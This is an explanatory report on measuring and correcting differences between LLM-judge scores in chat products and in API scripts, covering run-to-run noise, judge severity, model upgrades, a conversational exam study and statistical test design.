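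Switching off sampling did not make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen3's accuracy averaged 79.4% for single runs with sampling, and was 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the randomness hurts performance. For all three judges, however, accuracy without sampling was lower than in a single sampled run by only about as much as it ordinarily varies between runs, while the majority vote had a clearer advantage.

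### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same score

At temperature 0 a judge should always choose its most likely next word, but the calculation behind that choice can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

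A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change how the servers divide up and order such sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but if a judge is almost equally likely to write 5 or 6, they can change which is more likely. In a longer reply, a different word early in the explanation can also lead to a different argument and a different mark.

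*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) tested five models through APIs with settings that should have produced identical replies. Accuracy on eight tasks still varied by up to 15% across ten runs. The researchers suggest that one cause may be that providers process several jobs together, but they didn't confirm this. In this experiment, the models gave answers rather than scoring them.

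Judges' verdicts vary in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose between pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1, with the answer order randomised. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. However, one of Sunkavalli's judges gave identical scores in every run at temperature 0.

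### When chance looks like a setting effect

Suppose a judge gives the pupil's answer about summer a 5 half the time and a 6 half the time, both in chat and through the API. The expected score is 5.5 in each, so the setting effect is zero. A teacher who runs each setting once will see one of four equally likely results:

| Chat | API | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | −1 |
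| 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

The two marks differ by a full point half the time. Chat looks more lenient as often as the API does, so the differences average to zero over many runs. With only one run in each setting, the teacher can't tell whether a difference is due to chance or to the setting.

If all of the lecturer's 400 essays were this close to the line between two marks, about 200 would get a different mark from the script than in chat, but the average difference would probably be less than a tenth of a point. A large number of changed marks is therefore not evidence that one setting is harsher, although the change would matter a great deal to a pupil whose 6 became a 5.

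## Grading systems in use: a chat-based exam and changing model versions

In a working grading system, the judge, its instructions, the conversation and the model version can all change at once. A university's chat-based exam and a large audit of essay scoring suggest how large the resulting differences can be. Neither compares a chat product with an API. The exam's grader ran through an API, although students typed in a chat window, and the essay audit compares judges and model versions on one API platform.

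### Grading during a conversation

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe a typed exam they tried out in an AI literacy course with eleven students. The students could repeat most of the assignments and completed 41 attempts, 40 of which received a grade. None of the grades counted towards the course.

Each exam used two instances of GPT-5.2, an interviewer that talked to the student and an evaluator that the student never saw. After every message, the evaluator read the conversation, updated its verdict on each criterion and told the interviewer what to ask next. At the end, it turned these verdicts into a grade of E (excellent), S (satisfactory), N (needs improvement) or U (unsatisfactory).

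The rubric gave less credit for answers that needed prompting. Suppose the exam asked why summers are warm. A student who explains unprompted that the Earth's tilt makes the sunlight steeper meets the criterion, but one who says so only after being asked "What does the tilt do to the angle of the sunlight?" partly meets it, because the question contains part of the answer.

After the course ended, Claude Fable 5 graded the transcripts with the same rubric and grading rules, without seeing the original grades. The live evaluator had given an E to 20 of the 40 attempts, while Claude gave an E to 2. The two agreed exactly on 35% of attempts and came within one level on 80%. When they disagreed, Claude most often gave an S where the live evaluator had given an E, citing the rule about prompting and that the top grade was meant to be rare.

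Challen and Zilles conclude that the live evaluator gave too much credit for answers drawn out by detailed follow-up questions. They tested this with a simulated student who knew all the material but gave only one fact per question. Such a student should get an S at most. The live system gave an E, while a grader that read the finished transcript gave an N. The evaluator had included terms from the reference answer in its guidance, the interviewer had passed them on, and the student then received credit for them.

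Something similar could happen in ordinary chat use. If a student improves an answer with a chatbot's help and then asks the chatbot to grade it, the chatbot may credit the student with its own suggestions. A script that grades only the final answer can't make that mistake, but it also can't discount the chatbot's help.

### How much of the gap came from the conversation

Claude was a different model from the live evaluator, and it read the whole transcript at once. To separate the effects of these two differences, Challen and Zilles had GPT-5.2 itself grade the finished transcripts.

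| Graders compared | What differed | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 live, Claude afterwards | Model and way of grading | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 live, GPT-5.2 afterwards | Way of grading | about a third |
| GPT-5.2 afterwards, Claude afterwards | Model | 65% |

Agreement with the live grades fell about as much when only the grading method changed as when the model changed too. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the evaluator graded, not from Claude being a different judge.

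The gap in top grades is harder to divide because the paper doesn't report how many E's GPT-5.2 gave when it read the finished transcripts. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude gave different grades to 14 of the 40 attempts, so GPT-5.2 gave at most 14 more E's than Claude, or 16 in all. At least 4 of the 18 missing top grades must therefore come from the way of grading. The true number is probably much higher, but these figures can't establish it.

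"Way of grading" also covers several differences. The live evaluator built on its own earlier verdicts, which could have anchored the later ones. It also had to plan the next question, so its instructions must have differed from those of a judge that only read. Replaying the same messages turn by turn to a judge that doesn't plan questions would help separate these causes.

The human graders didn't settle which grades were right. Both authors graded the same ten transcripts without seeing the machine's grades. They agreed exactly on six and came within one level on nine. The two judges that read finished transcripts had similar agreement, with seven exact matches and nine within one level. On the remaining transcript, one author gave an E and the other an N, partly because one averaged the parts of the exam while the other followed the stated policy of using the weakest part.

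One author graded more leniently than both of those judges. The other, who had written the rubric, graded more strictly and closer to the judges. The live grades were at the lenient end of the range, but within it. The evidence that the live evaluator departed from its written rubric is therefore stronger than the evidence that it overrated the students' understanding. The ten transcripts also over-represented cases where the machines' grades differed.

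Claude and GPT-5.2 may grade more alike than most pairs of models. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026), three models independently graded the finished transcripts of 36 spoken exams at New York University. Claude's average score was 13.0 out of 20, GPT-5's was 13.7 and Gemini's was 16.3. If Challen and Zilles had chosen Gemini as their second judge, the choice of model might have mattered more. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, although the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them.

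### Equal correlations, different marks

Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit is the largest study of severity in this area. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on five criteria worth 200 points apiece. Compared with human scores from public correction services, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points between the two models.

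Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. Across all twelve judges, the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting 200 points from every essay's score would leave it unchanged. A school that chose between these judges by correlation would not know that one might fail many more pupils than the other.

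The 219-point spread is more certain than the claim that any one judge is too harsh, because the corpus doesn't record who gave the human scores. For 1,400 American essays, the audit had scores from two trained raters. On each of the four essay tasks, the two raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the averages of the most and least severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. A wider spread is expected from eleven judges than from two people, but after an adjustment for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

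Severity differences of this size are a further reason to match models when comparing chat with an API.

### Version upgrades with no common direction

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. A positive number means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
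| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 shifted scores by 13% of the scale. If a school changed models between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would appear to have declined by 133 points. Sunkavalli predicted that upgrades would change severity but not agreement with human scores, yet agreement changed in four of the five cases. The agreement measure used here, unlike correlation, is partly sensitive to severity.

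These comparisons can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that served them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by scoring research proposals with fixed copies of downloadable models. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written comments distinguished between them. Switching from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but scoring the proposals twice with a single version also replaced about 45% on average.

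Upgrading a judge model can change its scores more than changing its system prompt does. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of papers on the "accept" side, and Opus 5.5 rated 12% that way. The Claude models ran through a program called Claude Code, and Guo then replaced its system prompt with a single line. Opus 4.6's share fell to 57%, while Opus 5.5 gave each of the 24 papers the same rating as before. The gap between the versions narrowed but was still 43 percentage points on the papers that both had reviewed.

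This comparison is directly relevant to hidden chat instructions, although Claude Code is neither an ordinary chat app nor a plain API call. A system prompt that strongly affects one model version may not affect the next.

Guo also found that the newer Opus model wrote harsher critiques. When the same judges rated critiques from both versions with the scores removed, the newer critiques alone lowered the acceptance share by 35 percentage points. OpenAI's models showed no comparable drop, accepting between 0% and 29% of the papers in every generation.

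### When chat changes and the script does not

Suppose a teacher uses a chat app and a script that both run Sonnet 4.5, and the setting effect is zero. If the app moves to Sonnet 4.6 and the script stays on a pinned version, chat could become 133 points stricter on essays like those in the audit. If the developer upgrades the script and the app stays behind, chat would look 133 points more lenient. Neither gap would come from hidden prompts or memory, and pinning the script would prevent only the second.

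OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record several changes that a ChatGPT user could easily have missed. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally reduced it for a third, Extended, which was not restored until 4 February. On 22 January, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. If a teacher had returned to an old GPT-5.1 chat to mark more work, a newer model would have done the scoring, with the old model's scores still in the conversation.

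OpenAI announced these changes, whereas xAI did not explain the jump in Grok's chat scores in November 2025. But users cannot tell from an announcement how a change will affect their marks.

The model behind a script can change too. For example, `chat-latest` points to ChatGPT's model, which OpenAI updated again on 24 November 2026. The September fix to image encoding improved results in the API and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but the notice does not mention ChatGPT.

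Even a dated model version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` that showed a strong effect in eight runs in May and none in eight runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update of the model. An unnoticed fault in the experiment could also have produced a result of exactly zero in all eight June runs, so this single case is weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated version.

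A pinned model can also become unavailable. Partway through the essay audit, the platform stopped accepting Sunkavalli's requests to Sonnet 4, which had already scored the Brazilian essays but not the American ones. When this happens, the script's owner has to switch to another judge.

### Recalibration, monitoring and separate calls

Sunkavalli tested three remedies on the essay data. These tests came after the pre-registered analysis, so they are more exploratory than the findings on severity and versions.

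The first was to recalibrate each judge with a reference set of human-scored essays. In the simplest version, the evaluator finds the difference between the judge's average and the human average on those essays, then adjusts all the judge's scores by that amount. Across the twelve judges, the typical error on other essays was 191 points without recalibration, 167 with 10 reference essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A small reference set therefore gave most of the possible improvement, but a large error remained because the judges and the human scorers disagreed about individual essays.

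That remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Recalibration with 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing human scores, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

Applying one adjustment to every essay also assumes that the judge is equally severe on weak and strong work. The judges were relatively harsher on the better essays in two of the four American essay tasks, showed no such pattern in the third, and were relatively harsher on the weaker essays in the fourth.

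Recalibration worked better for comparing groups across an upgrade. With 100 reference essays for each version, it reduced the false 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost zero on average. In 95% of simulated cases, the remaining difference was within 13 points of zero.

The second remedy was a monitor that scores the same essays with the old and new versions and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. With 20 essays, each scored three times per version, it detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

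This is because individual essays' scores change by different amounts. The standard deviation of these changes was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of models. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average change is therefore about 11 to 23 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but may not be small enough to detect one of 19. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to about 5 to 10 points.

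The teacher could use the same check to compare a chat product before and after an update, if they had saved scores from before the update. Running sixty fresh chats is tedious but possible.

A team that tests for a change after every new score needs a stricter method. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), an ordinary significance test repeated after every score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method accounts for repeated checks and correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs of one test. Because it rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items, it can also distinguish a harsher judge from weaker student work. But a team that checks only the average score could mistake a failure like Mistral's for greater leniency. The new version looked somewhat more lenient, but it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

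The third remedy addresses halo, the tendency for a general impression of an essay to influence the score on every criterion. For example, a strong argument may also raise the grammar score. Six cheaper judges scored 125 essays either on all five criteria in one request or on each criterion in a separate request. With separate requests, the median halo, measured as the correlation between criterion scores that essay quality doesn't explain, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Halo fell for five of the six judges.

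A chat user who asks for five marks in one reply may therefore get a less informative profile than someone whose script makes five calls. Asking for each mark in a fresh chat should help in the same way, though the audit didn't test a chat product. The audit also doesn't show that LLM judges have more halo than people. The pre-registered comparison suggested that judges had more halo than trained raters, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. On the same essays and criteria, no judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters.

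### What a deployed system reveals and what it confounds

A controlled experiment can find only the problems its designer thought to test. Before students used the chat-based exam, Challen and Zilles ran it with eleven simulated students, some of whom tried to cheat. The exam covered an invented scientific procedure that no model could know from its training. The final version passed all 619 automated checks. But the simulated students did not include one who knew the material but waited to be asked, so the tests missed the leniency that appeared with real students. Once Challen and Zilles had found the fault in the transcripts, they could build the controlled test that reproduced it.

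Deployment also includes conditions that are hard to arrange in a laboratory, such as how real students answer and models being withdrawn mid-project, but too many of these conditions change together. Eleven students produced all 41 attempts at the chat-based exam, so the attempts aren't independent. After the first assignment, the researchers changed the evaluator to keep asking questions longer, which gave it more chances to draw out answers.

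The grader also influenced the conversations it graded. If a grader accepts an answer too early and moves on, the transcript lacks the answers that a stricter one might have obtained. Having another grader score the transcript later can show what grade it would give that conversation, but not what grade the student would have received if it had run the exam.

Human checking can also hide a judge's behaviour. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), instructors reviewed every score from an automatic grader of programming notebooks before students saw it. This protects students, but a released score may reflect an instructor's correction as well as the judge's severity.

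Comparisons between terms have similar problems. In the spoken exam at New York University, the average score for designing experiments rose from 1.94 to 2.70 out of 4 after Ipeirotis and Rizakos gave the topic more class time. But the students were different, the examiner asked fewer confusing multi-part questions, and the model that assigned the final grades had changed. Better teaching is a plausible explanation, but these other changes could also have contributed.

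The record of which models graded the autumn exams is also doubtful. Ipeirotis and Rizakos list Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for exams that began on 12 December 2025, but those models came out in February and March 2026. They took the autumn names from the system's configuration and the spring names from stored grade records, so someone may have updated the configuration after the autumn grading.

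## How to test whether a judge's scores depend on the setting

To find out whether the script will mark like ChatGPT, the lecturer with four hundred essays needs to score the same set of essays in both settings. Scoring one essay once in each isn't enough, because two marks can differ by a point from run-to-run variation alone. Most of the statistical methods for this test come from work that compares models, prompts or graders rather than chat and API, but the calculations are the same.

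### Setting up the comparison

The essays should cover the range of quality that the judge will see, with plenty near the pass mark, where a small shift in score can change the result. A single mid-scale text, like the one Scarso and colleagues used, can't show how much the gap between chat and API varies from text to text. The scores of twenty essays by the same pupil may all shift together, so they provide less information than the scores of twenty essays by different pupils. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

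The lecturer then decides on one request, with the same rubric, scale and wording for both settings, and one rule for turning prose replies into numbers. The lecturer also chooses the API model and reasoning effort closest to the chat product's, and submits each essay in a new chat with memory off and in its own API request. Chat and API runs should alternate or, as in the audit by Wang and colleagues, run at the same time, so that a product update isn't mistaken for an effect of the setting. These conditions suit the route question. For the typical-use question, the lecturer would mark in chat as usual.

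Saving every reply is useful because the average score may not be close to any individual score, as happened with Grok 4.1 Fast's chat scores for the contested statement.

Refusals and unreadable replies should each be counted separately. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes an evaluation in which the judge, Claude, refused to score two of six safety questions whatever the answer was. The average then covered only four questions, and nothing in the original report indicated this. If a judge refuses in only one setting, the lecturer can at least calculate how much the missing scores could change the average difference between settings. Suppose the judge refuses to score 2 of 40 essays in chat, both of which average 4 through the API, and scores the other 38 an average of 0.30 points higher in chat. The average difference over all 40 would be about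 0.14 points if the judge would have given both refused essays a 1 in chat, and about 0.59 if it would have given them a 10.

Two extra comparisons show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, where the researchers know that a difference exists. The lecturer could compare two batches of API scores, which should give a difference near zero. They could then add an instruction to mark strictly, which should lower the scores. If the two API batches differ clearly, or the strict instruction seems to have no effect, something is wrong with the procedure and its result for chat is unreliable.

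### How many texts and how many repeats

The estimated setting effect is the mean of the essay-by-essay differences between chat and API averages. Its standard error, the typical error from using a limited number of essays and runs, is

√((σ_d² + 2σ_r²/k) / n)

where n is the number of essays, k is the number of runs per essay in each setting, σ_d is the spread (standard deviation) of the true differences between essays, and σ_r is the run-to-run spread. The 2 appears because scores vary from run to run in both settings.

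In this invented example, the judge is truly 0.30 points more lenient in chat on a 10-point scale, with σ_d = 0.6 and σ_r = 1.0. The last column gives the chance that an ordinary significance test at the 5% level detects the difference.

| Essays | Runs per setting | Total calls | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 0.24 | 23% |
| 40 | 5 | 400 | 0.14 | 59% |
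| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.11 | 79% |

With 400 calls, scoring 200 essays once in each setting gives a more precise answer than scoring 40 essays five times in each. Adding essays reduces both parts of the error, but adding repeats reduces only the run-to-run part, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also points out. With 40 essays, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 0.6/√40, or about 0.09.

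Repeats are still useful. If the judge scores each essay only once, the lecturer can't tell how much of the variation between essays is chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large benchmarks scored by LLM judges need to be, used three runs per item because noise can't be estimated from a single run. Repeats also help when texts are scarce. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, and in an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers to them cuts the standard error of a comparison between two models from 4% to between 1% and 2%.

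Using different essays in the two settings would make the comparison less precise, because one group may contain better essays. If the essays' expected scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, scoring 40 essays once in chat and 40 others once through the API gives a standard error of 0.50 instead of 0.24.

Miller gives a more general formula that allows a different spread and number of runs on each side, which matters because chat scores often vary more. For a judge like GPT-5.2, whose API score for the contested statement never changed, extra runs would have helped only in chat.

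Miller advises against lowering the API's temperature to get rid of the noise, because that can also change the average. The default temperature is the better choice for the test unless the lecturer's script will run at temperature 0.

### Statistical models for many judges and texts

A school that wants to test five judges could repeat this calculation five times. A mixed-effects model instead analyses all the scores together and separates the sources of variation. A simple version is

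score = text + judge + setting + judge × setting + text × setting + run-to-run variation

The text term is each essay's general score level, and the judge term is each judge's usual severity. The setting term is the shift that all the judges share. The terms with × measure how particular judges or texts depart from that shift. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a similar structure for altered requests, with a shift common to all judges and a deviation for each one. In Scarso and colleagues' February results, the judge × setting term would be large, because some judges were much stricter in chat and others more lenient.

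The assumptions behind such a model can greatly change the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues got an interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points for their accuracy gap from a model that let the gap vary between benchmarks. When they kept the nine benchmarks and seven products fixed and resampled only the questions, they estimated a gap of 3.2 points, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.6. The narrow interval is valid for those benchmarks and products, but only the wide one allows for the possibility that other benchmarks would have given a different answer.

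Scoring ten thousand essays with one judge could measure that judge's setting effect very precisely and still reveal almost nothing about another's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only adding judges, not items, can remove judge-specific error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that confidence intervals that don't account for the choice of judge and prompt become less trustworthy as the sample grows, because they shrink around an estimate that still contains the error from those choices.

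Three or four judges are too few to describe judges in general. In a tutorial with simulated ratings, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) used a sample of three models to estimate how much severity varied between models, and got 0.077 with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests that researchers with so few models can limit their claims to the ones they tested. Steady API scores are little reassurance either. In the same tutorial, repeated runs of a single model and prompt agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of one score fell to 0.74 when it also had to hold for other models and prompts.

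Scores in whole numbers with a top and a bottom don't fit the simple equation perfectly, since a judge can't give an 11. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for assessing automated graders, handle this with an ordered logistic model. It places each piece of work on a hidden continuous scale, which a series of cutpoints divides into scores. The chance of a score no higher than j is given by

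logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

where c_j is the cutpoint above score j, φ is the work's position on the hidden scale, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. An essay exactly at the cutpoint between 5 and 6 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 6. If chat moves every essay up by 0.5 on the hidden scale, that chance rises to 62%. For an essay 4 units below the cutpoint, it rises only from 1.8% to 2.9%. One setting effect can therefore produce large changes near a boundary and almost none elsewhere.

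Dubois and colleagues built the framework to compare human and automated graders, and tested it on simulated data. An evaluator can use it to compare a judge's scores in chat with its scores through an API. The hierarchical version estimates each grader's severity separately but pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average, which helps when some graders have scored few items. Because the models are Bayesian, they give a range of plausible values for each effect. They can also show why two sets of scores disagree, when an evaluator who saw only the poor agreement might blame random noise. In one simulated case, agreement between graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's systematic severity.

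### Testing whether two settings are close enough

Suppose the lecturer scores 40 essays once in each setting and finds chat 0.20 points more lenient, with a standard error of 0.24. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the settings agree. The data would also fit a true difference of half a point, which the test may have been too small to detect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as evidence of no effect.

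An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference between the settings is too small to matter. The lecturer first states a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, such as half a point. The settings count as equivalent only if the data rule out differences of half a point or more in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The table shows the four possible outcomes for one run per setting and a margin of 0.5, using the standard errors from the invented example.

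| Essays | Estimated difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.60 | −0.28 to 0.68 | Undetermined |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 | −0.01 to 0.41 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.09 to 0.51 | Equivalent, but significantly different |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.39 to 0.81 | Significantly different, not equivalent |

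In the third row, chat is almost certainly more lenient, but by less than the lecturer cares about.

The lecturer has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because afterwards it would be too easy to pick one that gives the desired answer. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. A school could base its margin on how many pupils a shift would move across the pass mark. When there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect, though this gives a small study a wide margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to reduce running costs, was as good as the original,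 and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

If the true difference is zero, Lakens's method gives the number of essays needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence as

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (σ_d² + 2σ_r²/k) / margin²

With the invented values and one run per setting, the test requires 81 essays for a margin of half a point and 324 for a quarter of a point. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.282, which would give only about a 60% chance of demonstrating equivalence. The test also requires more essays as the true difference approaches the margin. If the judge is 0.30 points more lenient in chat, 200 essays give about a 58% chance of demonstrating equivalence within half a point.

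### Adding one layer at a time

Once the lecturer has found a gap between the chat and API scores, they can look for its cause by starting with a bare API call, containing only the rubric and the essay, and adding the features of a chat session one by one.

| Request | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bare API call | 5.20 | – |
| Published chat system prompt added | 5.30 | +0.10 |
| Eleven earlier essays and their marks added | 5.55 | +0.25 |
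| "This is my essay" added | 5.70 | +0.15 |
| Reply in prose instead of a bare number | 5.65 | −0.05 |
| Ordinary chat session | 6.00 | +0.35 |

The four added layers account for 0.45 points of the 0.80-point gap, and most of that comes from the earlier essays. Each change in the table needs its own paired test because its standard error is similar to that of the whole gap. It is also worth testing each layer alone, since the order in which layers are added may matter. For example, the system prompt might have a larger effect once the request contains a conversation. If a layer adds a lot of text, its effect also needs to be compared with that of adding irrelevant text of the same length.

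The lecturer can test the program that extracts scores by running two versions of it, for free, on the same saved replies. In a small test by Singh, changing the rule for extracting answers to arithmetic problems raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its replies were identical.

The last 0.35 points are the remainder, the part of the gap that the lecturer can't reproduce. Wang and colleagues divide the path from prompt to answer into nine layers. Among these, they couldn't observe the exact model weights or how the provider's servers scheduled and grouped requests, and they could only partly check for hidden routing. Any of these could contribute to a remainder, as could differences between the published system prompt and the real one. The lecturer can narrow it down by changing settings in the chat product, such as starting a new chat or turning off memory, but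 only for features that users can control.

A remainder of zero wouldn't prove that the lecturer had rebuilt the chat product, because two errors could cancel out. An outdated system prompt, for example, might raise scores by as much as a missing filter lowers them. Comparing individual essays is a stricter check, since the errors are less likely to cancel out on every essay.

### A higher average, a new order or a change in accuracy

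Chat can change a judge's scores in three ways, each of which requires a separate measurement. This invented example gives a teacher's scores for three essays, the judge's scores through the API, and three possible sets of the judge's scores in chat.

| | Teacher | API | Chat, higher average | Chat, new order | Chat, wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Essay B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
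| Essay C | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Average score | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average distance from teacher | – | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0 |

Only the "higher average" column shows a setting effect. In the "new order" column, the average stays at 6, but essay A now scores higher than essay B. In the "wider spread" column, the average and the order stay the same, but every score now matches the teacher's.

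Singh found many such hidden changes between two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 arithmetic problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. For scores, σ_d measures this kind of change. To estimate it, the lecturer calculates the difference between settings for each essay, takes the variance of those differences across essays, and subtracts the part due to chance, 2σ_r²/k. With five runs per setting and σ_r = 1.0, an observed variance of 0.76 leaves 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36, so σ_d is 0.6. If σ_d is close to zero, all the essays shift by about the same amount and keep their order.

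For verdicts or grades, the lecturer can compare agreement between the settings with agreement within each one. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested reworded instructions this way. They sent each item to a judge four times, twice with each wording, and measured how much lower agreement was between wordings than between identical requests. The lecturer can use the same design by having the judge score each essay twice in chat and twice through the API.

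The method can fail when a judge is very inconsistent, because its agreement with itself is already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording seemed to affect a judge less inside an agent harness (software that lets a model carry out tasks) than through a direct API call. This happened because the judge's agreement with itself had fallen even more than its agreement between wordings. They therefore don't interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90. Erratic scores in a chat product could similarly hide a real difference from the API.

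Measuring accuracy requires human scores, preferably from more than one person. In Kishore's simulated data, the reliability of human scores was 0.69 with one rater and 0.87 with three. LLM scores can agree closely with human scores and still be biased. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated LLM scores, and they still met every conventional standard for agreement. Relative to the human scores, they rose by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for every extra 9.5 words. Without human scores, the lecturer can still check whether the difference between chat and API scores grows with essay length.

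## How to reduce the effect or correct for it

A lecturer who finds that ChatGPT gives marks half a point higher than the API script can remove the difference between the settings, correct the scores afterwards, or limit any claims to the setting they tested. Removing the difference is safest because it doesn't require assumptions about how scores in the two settings relate.

Using only one setting is the most complete way to remove the bias. If the lecturer tests the rubric by running the script on a handful of essays, the trial marks and the final marks both come through the API. Colleagues who don't write code could use a simple web form that sends each essay through the API. The form would feel much like a chat window but have none of the chat product's memory or hidden instructions.

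### Removing differences between the settings

When people have to grade in both settings, they can still match many of the conditions.

| Measure | What it removes | Through an API | In a chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Effects of earlier essays, marks and memories | One request per essay | A new chat per essay with memory off |
| Pinned version | Unannounced changes of model | Available for many models | Not available |
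| Neutral wording | Hints about the user, the stakes or the expected mark | One template for all essays | The same template, pasted in |
| Hidden authorship and earlier scores | Favour or severity towards an author, and anchoring | Delete them before sending | Delete them before pasting or uploading |
| Fixed scale | Shifts caused by different ranges or undefined scores | State it in the template | State it in the template |
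| Fixed output format | Unreadable replies and different rules for extracting a mark | The developer can enforce it | The user can only ask for it |

Someone grading in a chat window can control what they type, but not the system prompt, the exact model version, the temperature or the provider's filters. They can at least record the product's label and the date. Hiding an earlier score from the judge is safer than telling the judge to ignore it, because GPT-4.1 graded almost as severely after such a warning as before.

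Fresh contexts make settings more alike, but they also remove information that a judge could use. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 to +50. They ran two models, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, in three conditions. The fitted curves imply that doubling a sum raised its rating by 12% to 15% when each sum had its own request, by 27% to 47% when the model could see its earlier ratings, and by 83% to 97% when all the sums were in one request. The models apparently used the other sums to spread their ratings across the scale, although the single request also changed the reply format.

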